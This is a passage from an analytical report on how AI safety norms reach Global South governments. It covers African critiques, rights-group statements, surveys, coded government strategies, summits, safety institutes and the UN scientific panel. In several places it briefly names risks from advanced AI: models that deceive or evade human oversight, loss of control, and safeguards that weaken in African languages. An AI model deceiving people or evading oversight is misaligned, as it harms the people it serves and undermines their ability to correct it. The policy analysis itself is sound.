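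### What Orembo thinks the tests miss

The version of the critique most useful to a Southern government comes from Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation based in Cape Town. Seymour's article appeared on an African website, but Orembo sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, so she passes the test of official access more clearly than almost any campaigner.

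In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a weapon. Deployment risks arise when a particular institution uses the system on a particular population. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and medical translation in a language nobody tested. The UN's scientific panel on AI found machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides", a mistake a model could make in a clinic even after passing every frontier safety test.

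Orembo's second argument is that a transparency report protects people only where journalists read it, a regulator follows it up and a court can award damages. The lack of such institutions is a particular problem for the milder AI risk norms, since incident reporting and voluntary commitments depend on somebody acting on the information.

She describes concerns about frontier risks such as deception, biological attacks and loss of control as legitimate. She proposes a regional safety institute, working through the African Union, that would test imported models in African languages and settings. In effect, she accepts independent testing but wants to change what the testers look for, which is localisation in Acharya's sense.

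Her distinction has limits. Some of her cases, such as a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, may involve no advanced model, so a safety institute would be the wrong body to fix them. The two kinds of risk can also overlap. A model that is good at breaking into computers is a model risk in a London laboratory, but it would probably do more damage in a country with no computer security response team.

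*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without any machine rebelling, if companies and states come to depend on AI so heavily that they no longer need human workers, voters or soldiers. Latin American writers on dependency have described a similar loss of control for decades, but they attribute it to foreign capital. A campaigner in Bogotá could therefore take up this version of the risk without adopting the Californian one about rebelling machines. However, this version is slower and vaguer, and it gives a government less to ban.

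### The statement of 29 September

In February 2025, many rights groups still dismissed existential risk from AI. *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025), a Le Monde op-ed by a coalition that included Amnesty International, called future existential risks "a distraction". Nineteen months later, more than 60 organisations and experts, including Nigeria's Media Rights Agenda, cited existential risk in their call for a moratorium on frontier AI. The two coalitions differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it shows that rights groups could now mention existential risk without treating it as their opponents' issue.

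The drafters attribute the existential threat to "experts" in a single sentence, then list the present harms in their own voice, as things the signatories have documented for years. The groups therefore claim authority only for what they know. The drafters connect the two kinds of harm by complaining that a few private companies are deciding how much danger everyone else should accept. A press-freedom group in Lagos can make that complaint without having an opinion on superintelligence.

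The drafters also used the companies' own words. Developers had recently accepted that they should slow down, and the signatories treat this as an admission, much as the campaigners Keck and Sikkink describe quoted governments' promises back to them. Seymour regards these warnings from the companies as marketing. The signatories' approach seems more productive because it works even if he is right about the companies' motive.

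The moratorium is less closely linked to the harms. Criminals clone voices with tools they already have, and a halt to new frontier models would leave those tools in circulation. The proposal addresses present harms mainly through its conditions for lifting the moratorium. Companies would have to carry out human rights and environmental checks along their whole supply chain, with criminal liability for executives, and accept strict controls on AI in sectors such as health and finance. A government that met all these conditions would have enacted most of the digital rights movement's older programme.

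This looks much like one of Hertel's backdoor moves. But Media Rights Agenda had already backed warnings about severe danger. The group's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* (2025) reports that its director, Edetaen Ojo, had endorsed the red-lines call a year earlier, both personally and for the organisation. The simplest reading is that the group wants both.

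Media Rights Agenda has uneven standing as a local voice. It has worked in Nigeria since the 1990s and helped lead the long campaign for the country's 2011 Freedom of Information Act, so Nigerian officials cannot easily dismiss it as a creation of the AI safety movement. But it joined this statement alongside other members of IFEX, a free-expression network with its secretariat in Toronto, and it has no mass membership that voted for a moratorium. The statement's total of more than 60 signatories is also a poor measure of Southern support, because it mixes individuals with organisations, and international bodies with national ones.

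### Networks with a Southern base

Three days after the moratorium statement, a largely Southern group published a letter with quite different advice. *Centering human rights in AI governance* (2026) came from MAP-AI, a project that launched shortly before the Delhi summit in February and is run by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi with the Global Network Initiative. The signatories welcome the new attention to AI's dangers and ask that it reinforce rather than displace older work on biased systems, data workers, surveillance and military AI.

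They disagree with the moratorium's supporters about method. They oppose a single comprehensive treaty with one global regulator and prefer several overlapping initiatives under human rights law. They also want narrowly drawn AI laws and warn governments against using urgency to justify closed decisions. Verma's fear of her own government helps explain this caution. She calls India's government authoritarian and expects it to use any new power over AI for surveillance and censorship, though she also thinks leaving companies alone is dangerous. Activists in such countries may see a strong regulator as another threat, which campaigners in Brussels seldom have to consider.

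MAP-AI's letter had 84 signatories by November, most of them based in the global majority, according to Pielemeier's *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026). Pielemeier compares it with three other recent letters, one by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies and two about independent evaluation. All four sets of signatories want independent oversight, but few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier concludes that the field lacks coordination. Another explanation is that people sign the letters their colleagues send them, in which case each list mostly reflects its signatories' professional contacts.

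Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, so he is comparing his own letter with other people's. The initiative is based in the United States, its members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the letter recommends the initiative's principles to AI companies. MAP-AI's signatories are Southern, as is half of its leadership, but it is linked to the industry it wants to restrain.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) has a firmer claim to local authorship. Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and about two dozen colleagues wrote it, most of them at African institutions. The group includes researchers on data rights and inequality, as well as Abungu and Nur Adan, who came to the subject through catastrophic risk. Their list of dangers starts with election deepfakes, dependence on foreign data systems and lost jobs. They propose an African safety institute, tests in more than 25 African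 languages and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety.

Orembo made a similar proposal a year later. This is modest evidence of a shared African position, but weaker than it may appear, because the authors move in the same circles and one of them also works at Research ICT Africa. Southern authorship also doesn't remove the problem of foreign funding. Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body, has paid for much of Research ICT Africa's work. That money still comes from a foreign government, though it may look more neutral than a Silicon Valley fortune.

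### What people outside the movement think

Surveys suggest that people in many Southern countries are more hopeful about AI than the activists who speak for them. In a 2024 poll by the market research company Ipsos, about 80 per cent of Indonesians and 77 per cent of Thais thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent of Americans. But Ipsos polls online, and in poorer countries its samples are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population. The poll also covered only one country in sub-Saharan Africa, South Africa.

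The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) is more useful for Kenya and India, because its interviewers reached people without internet access. Only 12 per cent of Kenyans and 14 per cent of Indians said they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Kenyan campaigners who claim that the public wants a pause, or ministers who claim that it has rejected one, are probably wrong. Neither survey asked about a pause, and most people have not been asked about one.

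Pew also asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89 per cent did, the highest share of the 25 countries. Verma and many other Indian digital rights activists do not. They are still legitimate local voices, because they have filed information requests and read surveillance contracts, which most respondents have not. But they cannot rest their case on public opinion. Indian officials who want to ignore them can cite the poll, even though the activists are a better source on how the police use facial recognition.

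## Do warnings about advanced AI fit development priorities?

Most Kenyans and Indians have heard little about AI, but many governments have written a good deal about it, and their documents give some idea of how officials weigh its dangers against its promise. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of the African Union and thirteen countries. (They mention twelve countries in their introduction, but list thirteen in their method and results.)

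They rated each document by hand because they judged the collection too small and too mixed for software to sort reliably. They classified each strategy's tone as enthusiastic (AI is an opportunity), instrumental (AI is a development tool that needs managing), or cautious. They also rated how strongly it stressed development, how much space it gave to safety, and how specific it was about enforcement and monitoring. For speeches, they added a label for the government's overall posture. "Development champions" talk mostly about growth, "governance advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine the two.

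Iluobe and Selvan divide AI safety risks into proximate and structural ones. Proximate risks come from systems already in use. For example, altered audio clips spread during Kenya's 2022 election. Structural risks include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

The table combines their ratings, starting with the strategies that scored highest on safety. A dash means they did not rate that government's strategy or speeches.

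| Government | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Posture in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
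| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low | Development champion |
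| Benin | Instrumental | Low | – | – |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | – | – |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – |
| Uganda | – | – | Low | Development champion |

Emphasis on development was high in all fourteen strategies and in every government's speeches except Morocco's, where it was medium. Nigeria links AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, declared in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Attention to safety varied much more. When governments discussed risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of structural risks anywhere.

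These ratings depend on very few documents, with an average of about three speeches or statements per government, so a single speech to investors could lower a government's safety score. Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language, and they report no check on whether two readers would give the same rating. Ethiopia's strategy scores medium-high on safety while its speeches score low, so a rating depends heavily on which documents are chosen. They also rated only African governments, so their results don't show whether African officials neglect structural risks more than French or Indonesian officials do.

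The safety rating covers ethics, data protection and risk management together, so Nigeria's "high" does not mean that its officials worry about losing control of AI. The claim that governments ignore structural risks also depends partly on how Iluobe and Selvan sort the topics. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms, which look much like the dependence and concentration of power that Iluobe and Selvan call structural. Some African governments may already be discussing structural risks under names that AI safety researchers do not use.

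### Is safety a luxury?

Economists call a good a luxury if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. If AI safety is a luxury, a government that lacks clinics and power stations is right to postpone it. Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation has some merit but is incomplete.

Iluobe and Selvan object that the most important risks are not distant, because disinformation, misused surveillance and job losses are already happening. This is a good reply about proximate risks, but governments already discuss those, so it does little to explain why they are silent on structural ones. Iluobe and Selvan are more persuasive when they argue that dependence builds up now, as ministries choose infrastructure and suppliers that will be hard to replace.

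They also argue that politics determines how much safety and growth compete. Technology companies help set the agenda, and optimistic talk about AI plays down its limits. This is plausible, but the research they cite is about the companies' influence on policy in general, and they do not trace any African strategy to a company's lobbying.

The safety ratings of the thirteen countries' strategies allow a rough test of the luxury argument. Rwanda and Ethiopia are among the poorest of the thirteen, and their strategies score medium-high on safety. Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire are more than twice as rich per head, but their strategies score low. Thirteen countries are too few to settle the matter, and all of them may be too poor for the effect to appear. Budgets would also be a better test than strategies, because writing a paragraph about safety costs almost nothing.

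Some AI safety norms cost more to follow than others. Signing a call for independent testing is nearly free, and some testing is cheap. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined twelve African projects that evaluated AI systems or the methods for testing them. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips for a speech-recognition study, and SAfriSenti, a South African project, had no outside funding. Neither tested whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, though, and none of the twelve projects combined permanent computing power, permanent staff and a mandate lasting several years.

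Iluobe and Selvan also say that governments favour proximate risks because existing regulators know how to deal with them. A data protection office can investigate a leak with a known victim, but no office handles concerns that too much power is becoming concentrated in California.

### The case from Nairobi

Researchers connected with Kenya's ILINA Program have argued since 2023 that Southern countries have their own reasons to worry about advanced AI. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) defines "highly capable AI" as systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. It gives six reasons to expect these systems to do the most damage where societies are already vulnerable.

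1. Lost exports. Many developing countries rely on cheap labour. If software can do call-centre work and robots can do factory work, companies can bring those jobs home.
2. Worse wars. Governments and armed groups could acquire far more autonomous weapons, much as foreign powers have reportedly supplied drones to both sides in Sudan.
3. Stronger dictatorships. AI agents could watch critics around the clock, in countries where courts, regulators and civil society are often too weak to stop it.
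4. Manipulation. People in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do. In sub-Saharan Africa, 66 per cent of adults could read in 2020, against 89 per cent worldwide.
5. Cultural subordination. Developers train models mostly on Western text and correct them with feedback that carries Western values.
6. Mass death. An advanced system might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and nobody yet has a reliable way of preventing this.

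These reasons would persuade different people. The loss of exports should worry a finance minister, who may nevertheless conclude that the country needs more AI, and faster. The argument about dictatorship would work better on opposition parties and courts, because a government that wants to watch its critics would see cheap surveillance as an advantage. The argument about manipulation is weaker, since it combines surveys of trust with studies of misinformation and offers no direct evidence that AI manipulates people more easily in poorer countries. Mass death is the only reason that would apply equally everywhere. Abungu and colleagues add that it would be especially unjust if a technology that mainly benefited the North killed people in the South.

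They want governments to act while companies are still building such systems, because they doubt domestic rules would work later. People can get around a national block with a virtual private network, and the data centres may be in another country. They also wrote that they knew of no Southern regulator that had investigated the use of AI. Brazil's data protection authority had come close in July 2024, when it temporarily stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts, so a government with a large market can probably do more at home than they acknowledged.

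The earlier work examines how Southern countries could influence what companies build. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) point out that India and Singapore could host the computers that train powerful models, that developers there could adapt open models into dangerous ones, and that companies hire workers in poorer countries to rate models' answers. In one count, software developers in India contributed 24.2 per cent of the AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, against 14 per cent for the United States. But that figure measures activity, and few of those projects would have been near the frontier.

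These technical routes matter much less for Africa. Of 62 countries in a 2023 index of AI capacity, South Africa came 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last. Most African governments would have to rely on diplomacy. Developing countries have often changed global rules that way, by voting and bargaining together. Abungu, Malonza and Adan warn that this influence could also weaken AI safety. If Southern governments came to believe that highly capable AI was essential for development, they might press for looser international rules and relax their own data and labour laws to attract AI companies. By 2026, much of the official language that Iluobe and Selvan collected expressed something close to that belief.

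### Four ways to restate the warning

Some researchers and officials have tried to connect advanced AI with concerns that Southern ministries already have, a tactic Acharya would call grafting. The main candidates are dependence, sovereignty, safety in local languages and fair access.

Campaigners can present gradual disempowerment as a new form of the dependence that Latin American writers have long criticised. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) takes its title from a classic of that tradition, Eduardo Galeano's *Open Veins of Latin America*. The paper describes how little leverage governments have over AI systems that run on foreign computers, and warns that philanthropy may add to the problem. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries, partly in the form of credits for using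 AI models. Independent evaluation of those programmes, and testing tools that work with any company's model, would reduce the risk that such aid deepens dependence.

*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes a bleak scenario in which advanced AI ends the economic need for large populations and the rich world bypasses much of the Global South instead of exploiting it. Poorer countries would then have less to bargain with, because a country that sells labour can threaten to withhold it. The paper also describes an optimistic scenario in which people in remote places get the same expert advice as people in rich cities.

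Dependence is a familiar worry, but this version of the warning focuses on who owns AI systems. A government could respond by building a powerful model of its own, which would do nothing to keep that model under control.

Sovereignty appeals to governments because it offers them more power. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* recommends that neighbouring countries share computing power, data and models, for example through a Southeast Asian research cloud, because few can build everything alone. Governments can also invoke sovereignty to keep out foreign inspectors or to gain more control over their own citizens, so sovereignty fits badly with independent testing unless governments have some say over the tests.

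Adan and colleagues show that an African government may have little say even when it takes part. Kenya's AI safety institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for an international test of AI agents in 2025, and its staff co-wrote the report. But Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Adan and colleagues conclude that access can perpetuate dependence when outsiders still control priorities, methods and publication. Poverty does not fully explain the division of work, since there is no record that Canada ran models either, and it is unclear from the documents whether either country wanted to. Sumaya Nur Adan also co-wrote the 2023 paper with Abungu, so these arguments come from a fairly small group of people.

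Failures in local languages are easier to measure. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which nine members of the international network of safety institutes, including Kenya, tested two open models in ten languages. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, within about 10 to 15 per cent. In Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. The results came mostly from single runs. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), a much larger study of 61 model configurations and 1.9 million responses, found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Claims that safeguards generally collapse outside English are therefore exaggerated.

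Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested models in ten African languages and found that they often failed to help with dangerous requests only because their answers were too poor to be useful. A model that barely understands Wolof may fail to help a fraudster because it writes nonsense, but that protection will disappear as its Wolof improves. Azime and colleagues also trained safety filters that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger, so better safeguards need not be expensive.

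Work on local languages gives African researchers a job that few outsiders could do, and officials can check the results. But a company that fixed its Yoruba safeguards would fully meet the demand for protection in that language, even if it was building a system that nobody could control.

Fair access to AI probably has the widest support among Southern governments and the least to do with AI's dangers. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), by South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, credits the Delhi summit with drawing attention to the need to share AI resources and narrow digital divides. Access alone restrains nobody, but it could be exchanged for safety commitments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Southern governments could similarly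 offer to require independent testing in return for computing power or cheap use of tested models. Many of them think the nuclear powers never kept their side of that treaty, so they would probably want access before they required testing.

Some Brazilians apply *antropofagia*, or digesting foreign ideas, to the whole Northern agenda on AI safety. The poet Oswald de Andrade summed up the concept in 1928 with the joke "Tupi, or not Tupi" (the Tupi are an indigenous people of Brazil). *Antropofagia* resembles localisation but puts more emphasis on offering the changed idea to the rest of the world.

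Two Brazilian research centres, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" for Brazil, which uses frontier models but does not build them. The institute has no budget or legal mandate yet. Some Latin Americans in AI safety doubt that regional projects are the best use of the few people available, and think most of those people would do more good in the United States, Europe or China.

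### Would limits protect the countries already ahead?

If governments restrict powerful AI models just as Indian or Brazilian companies learn to build them, they could repeat the mistake rich countries made when they burned coal for two centuries and then asked others to stop. This objection adds an economic grievance to the complaint that extinction warnings are a foreign agenda, and repeating the warnings does not answer it.

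*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that restricting access to advanced chips for American security, an approach it calls "security-through-scarcity", holds poorer countries back and makes them depend on Northern services. It also argues that the approach misses real dangers, because Ukraine's army is already using small models on modest hardware. The US Commerce Department took this approach in January 2025, when it issued rules that gave allies easy access to advanced chips, denied them to hostile countries and set quotas for others. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the rules, and in December 2025 the US government allowed sales of high-end chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. The paper is about export controls, so its argument does not automatically apply to a pause or a testing rule.

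A threshold based on computing power can spare small developers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Adan and colleagues, Lelapa AI in South Africa trained its InkubaLM model on eight A100 chips. Each of these chips can do at most about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. To reach the threshold, the eight chips would need

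10^26 / (8 × 3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 4 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 1,270 years. Chip quotas are more damaging to such developers, because they can limit a university in Nairobi whether or not it is building anything dangerous.

A slowdown in frontier AI could help or hurt the countries that are behind, depending on what governments restricted. If governments limited how powerful new models could be, those countries could keep improving their models until they reached the limit, and the gap would narrow. If governments stopped all new training but let the leading companies go on selling their existing models, those companies would keep their customers and data centres, and nobody could catch up.

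Abungu, Malonza and Adan describe two cases in which developing countries changed rules that threatened to hold them back. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that developing countries needed room to grow. The agreement says that developed countries should lead by cutting emissions across their economies, and only encourages the others to move in that direction. In 2001, after pressure from African countries, India, Brazil and others, members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license medicines without the patent owner's consent. Two years later, they let countries without drug factories import copies. An AI agreement could similarly place its duties on the leading companies first and give poorer countries access to tested models.

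Neither precedent fits AI exactly. A climate treaty can impose lighter duties on Rwanda because the country emits very little, but one dangerous model could harm people everywhere, whoever trained it. An exemption would be safe only for countries that could not build such a model, and it would have to end once they could. India is unlikely to accept that. Favourable wording may also help less than expected. By most accounts, only Rwanda has imported medicine under the 2003 decision, when it bought AIDS drugs from a Canadian company.

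Gupta and Reddie would test what AI systems can do, regardless of their size. This would identify dangerous small models without restricting harmless large ones. But they would assign the testing to American public bodies, and they acknowledge that central testing can become a bottleneck that favours people with privileged access to it. Developers in the Global South might then need American certification instead of permission to buy chips.

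Campaigners for a slowdown also have to compete with what China offers. In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). Twenty-nine countries, including Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding document. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and called open-source AI a "historic opportunity". That is only about eight places a year for each member of the G77, but it is more than a slowdown would give those governments.

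### What still counts as safety?

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that India and the Global South closely associate AI safety with inclusion and institutional readiness. He also called fair access to computing power and data essential. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* takes a similarly broad view. It covers immediate and remote risks and warns that existing vulnerabilities could make them more severe in Africa.

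Some critics consider the usual meaning of safety still too narrow. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that it found no attempts to address anti-Black racism in the AI safety literature, and draws on the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter to argue that the field does not mean to protect everyone. Even a narrow definition of safety therefore involves choosing whose injuries matter.

A broad meaning of "AI safety" does little harm in the title of a summit, which has to attract governments with different worries, but it causes problems in a rule, which has to state who must do what. A model can fail a safety test in Amharic, and a developer can fail to report an incident, but nobody can fail at "inclusion" until someone defines the obligation and who owes it to whom. If a government could claim progress on AI safety by receiving a shipment of chips, the term would no longer mean a limit on anyone.

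Kenya's tasks for the 2025 agent tests kept the usual meaning of safety but changed the examples to fraud, phishing and impersonation. Kenyans already know these crimes, and frontier safety researchers also want to measure how well AI agents can commit them. But automated scoring in the tests was least reliable in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu, so a Kenyan official who wanted to use the results would still need people in Kenya to check them.

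## Through which official channels do AI risk norms reach governments?

Kenya wrote its fraud and phishing tests for an international network of government institutes, and that network grew out of a series of AI summits. Officials who have never met a campaigner may still learn about AI risk at a summit, from a UN panel or from a foreign law they use as a model. Governments and companies that want fewer rules also reach them through the same channels.

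### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose whom to invite. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration. Eleven of the signatories belong to the G77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. China signed too. No Caribbean or Pacific island state took part.

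In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. The three African governments that signed therefore accepted the idea of safety testing in 2023, although the declaration does not require independent testers.

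Ministers at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. Their examples included models that help make chemical weapons and models that evade human oversight. The next two summits attracted many more countries and produced much weaker texts.

| Summit | Southern signatories | How the text treats the dangers of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
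| Bletchley, November 2023 | Eleven G77 members and China | Possible catastrophic harm, from misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | A similar group, with Mexico but without China | Severe risks, and a plan to set thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Many more, including China, Senegal, South Africa and Uruguay | A short passage on trust and safety, partly about earlier promises |
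| Delhi, February 2026 | The widest group so far | A paragraph on security, with voluntary measures |

Eighty-six countries and two international organisations had endorsed the Delhi declaration by 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The full text, reproduced in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "risk", "harm" or "safety". Most of it concerns access to AI, skills, science and growth. The closest it comes to a testing norm is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that countries and organisations are free not to use.

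The United States refused to sign in Paris, where Vice-President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety". It signed in Delhi, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had just told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute took the signature as evidence that the industry approved of the agenda. She has a point, because a text that Kratsios could sign is unlikely to restrain an American company.

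Richer countries began the move away from "safety" that India continued when it chose "Impact" for its summit, so the order of events does not support blaming the weaker texts on Southern governments that cared more about growth. France changed the name of its summit from "Safety" to "Action". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute that June. Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya and Rwanda signed both the strong text at Bletchley and the weak one in Paris, so their signatures may reflect what the host had drafted more than what they believed.

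Emulation fits the summits best of the four mechanisms of diffusion, as it usually does with joint statements. Hosts want many signatories, so they have a reason to choose wording that nobody will refuse. India delayed its declaration by a day to collect more signatures.

Campaigners also use the summits to reach officials. PauseAI emailed governments before Delhi, and AI Safety Connect holds an event at each summit. Its Delhi panel included Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Teo compared AI rules to the distance that aircraft must keep on a runway, which regulators set only after long research and simulation. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the event, called for a slowdown in the leading laboratories.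 Asked for priorities for the next twelve months, Teo wanted an updated research agenda and better testing tools, and Gobind wanted lasting institutions. These ministers evidently found testing an easier norm to adopt than a pause.

### The network of institutes

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only member without a high-income economy, and people often describe it as the only one from the Global South, though Singapore also belongs to the G77. No Latin American government has joined, even as an observer.

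Diplomacy probably explains Kenya's membership in the network better than technical capacity does. Kenya came last in the 2023 index of AI capacity and had not signed the Seoul statement that led to the network. The US Commerce Department named it a founding member in September 2024, four months after President Ruto's state visit to Washington.

Kenya has mainly contributed content that other members could not easily produce, such as the fraud scenarios and the Kiswahili tests, and has been less visible in the work on methods. Members completed their first guidance for outside evaluators when they met in Seoul in 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. The guidance covers choosing a benchmark, making two evaluations comparable and drawing out the most a model can do. Singapore, Canada and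 France also published their own papers. The French institute advised evaluators who are short of time, computing power and staff to identify first which decision a test will inform and to begin with light tests, advice that Kenya's institute probably needs more than France's does.

The network offers Southern officials the best opportunity to learn because its members run tests together and compare results. Officials learn how to test models, but the network would give a finance minister in Nairobi little proof that an institute is worth its budget.

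In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents public trust as vital to the adoption of AI. At Bletchley, governments had a different reason for testing, which was to prevent catastrophe. The new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

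The work has changed less than the name. Canada's paper, for instance, argues for openness about test methods but would withhold details that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Southeast Asian governments kept the word "safety" when they set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network under Malaysia's chairmanship in 2025. Gobind warned the audience in Delhi that standards would have no effect without an agency to enforce them, and ASEAN may find it hard to create one because it tends to rely on informal agreement.

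### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

Barbados did not take part in the Bletchley summit and does not belong to the network, but it is a UN member. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who announced the call for red lines. The members also include Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras.

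The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026 and warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to the IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise its findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The amount of software work that AI agents can do is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries. The panel traced the divide between countries to unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well as unequal access.

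The panel also argued that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. African negotiators defended similar precautionary reasoning for GM crops, so officials from environment ministries may find the argument familiar. The co-chairs refused to recommend any policy because they thought doing so would politicise the panel. That restraint should help them with governments that distrust campaigners, particularly since Ressa and Bengio have both campaigned for red lines. In a UN News interview republished by allAfrica (2026), Bengio said more bluntly that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable.

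The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the meeting, which was the first international discussion of AI for 111 of the participating countries. That count must leave out the UNESCO recommendation of 2021, which every member state adopted, but it suggests how few governments the summits had reached.

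The organisers spent six months on consultations before the dialogue and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is some of the best available evidence that states and the people who lobby them have different priorities. But a government that ranked safety second may still care about it a good deal, and the ranking does not separate rich governments from poor ones. Tammsaar said that developing countries fear AI will move so fast that they can never catch up.

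Guterres tried to combine the two concerns, capacity and safety. In Delhi he had proposed a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power, and said the sum was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN India, 2026). In Geneva he named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities, so governments interested in the fund would at least hear the case for red lines.

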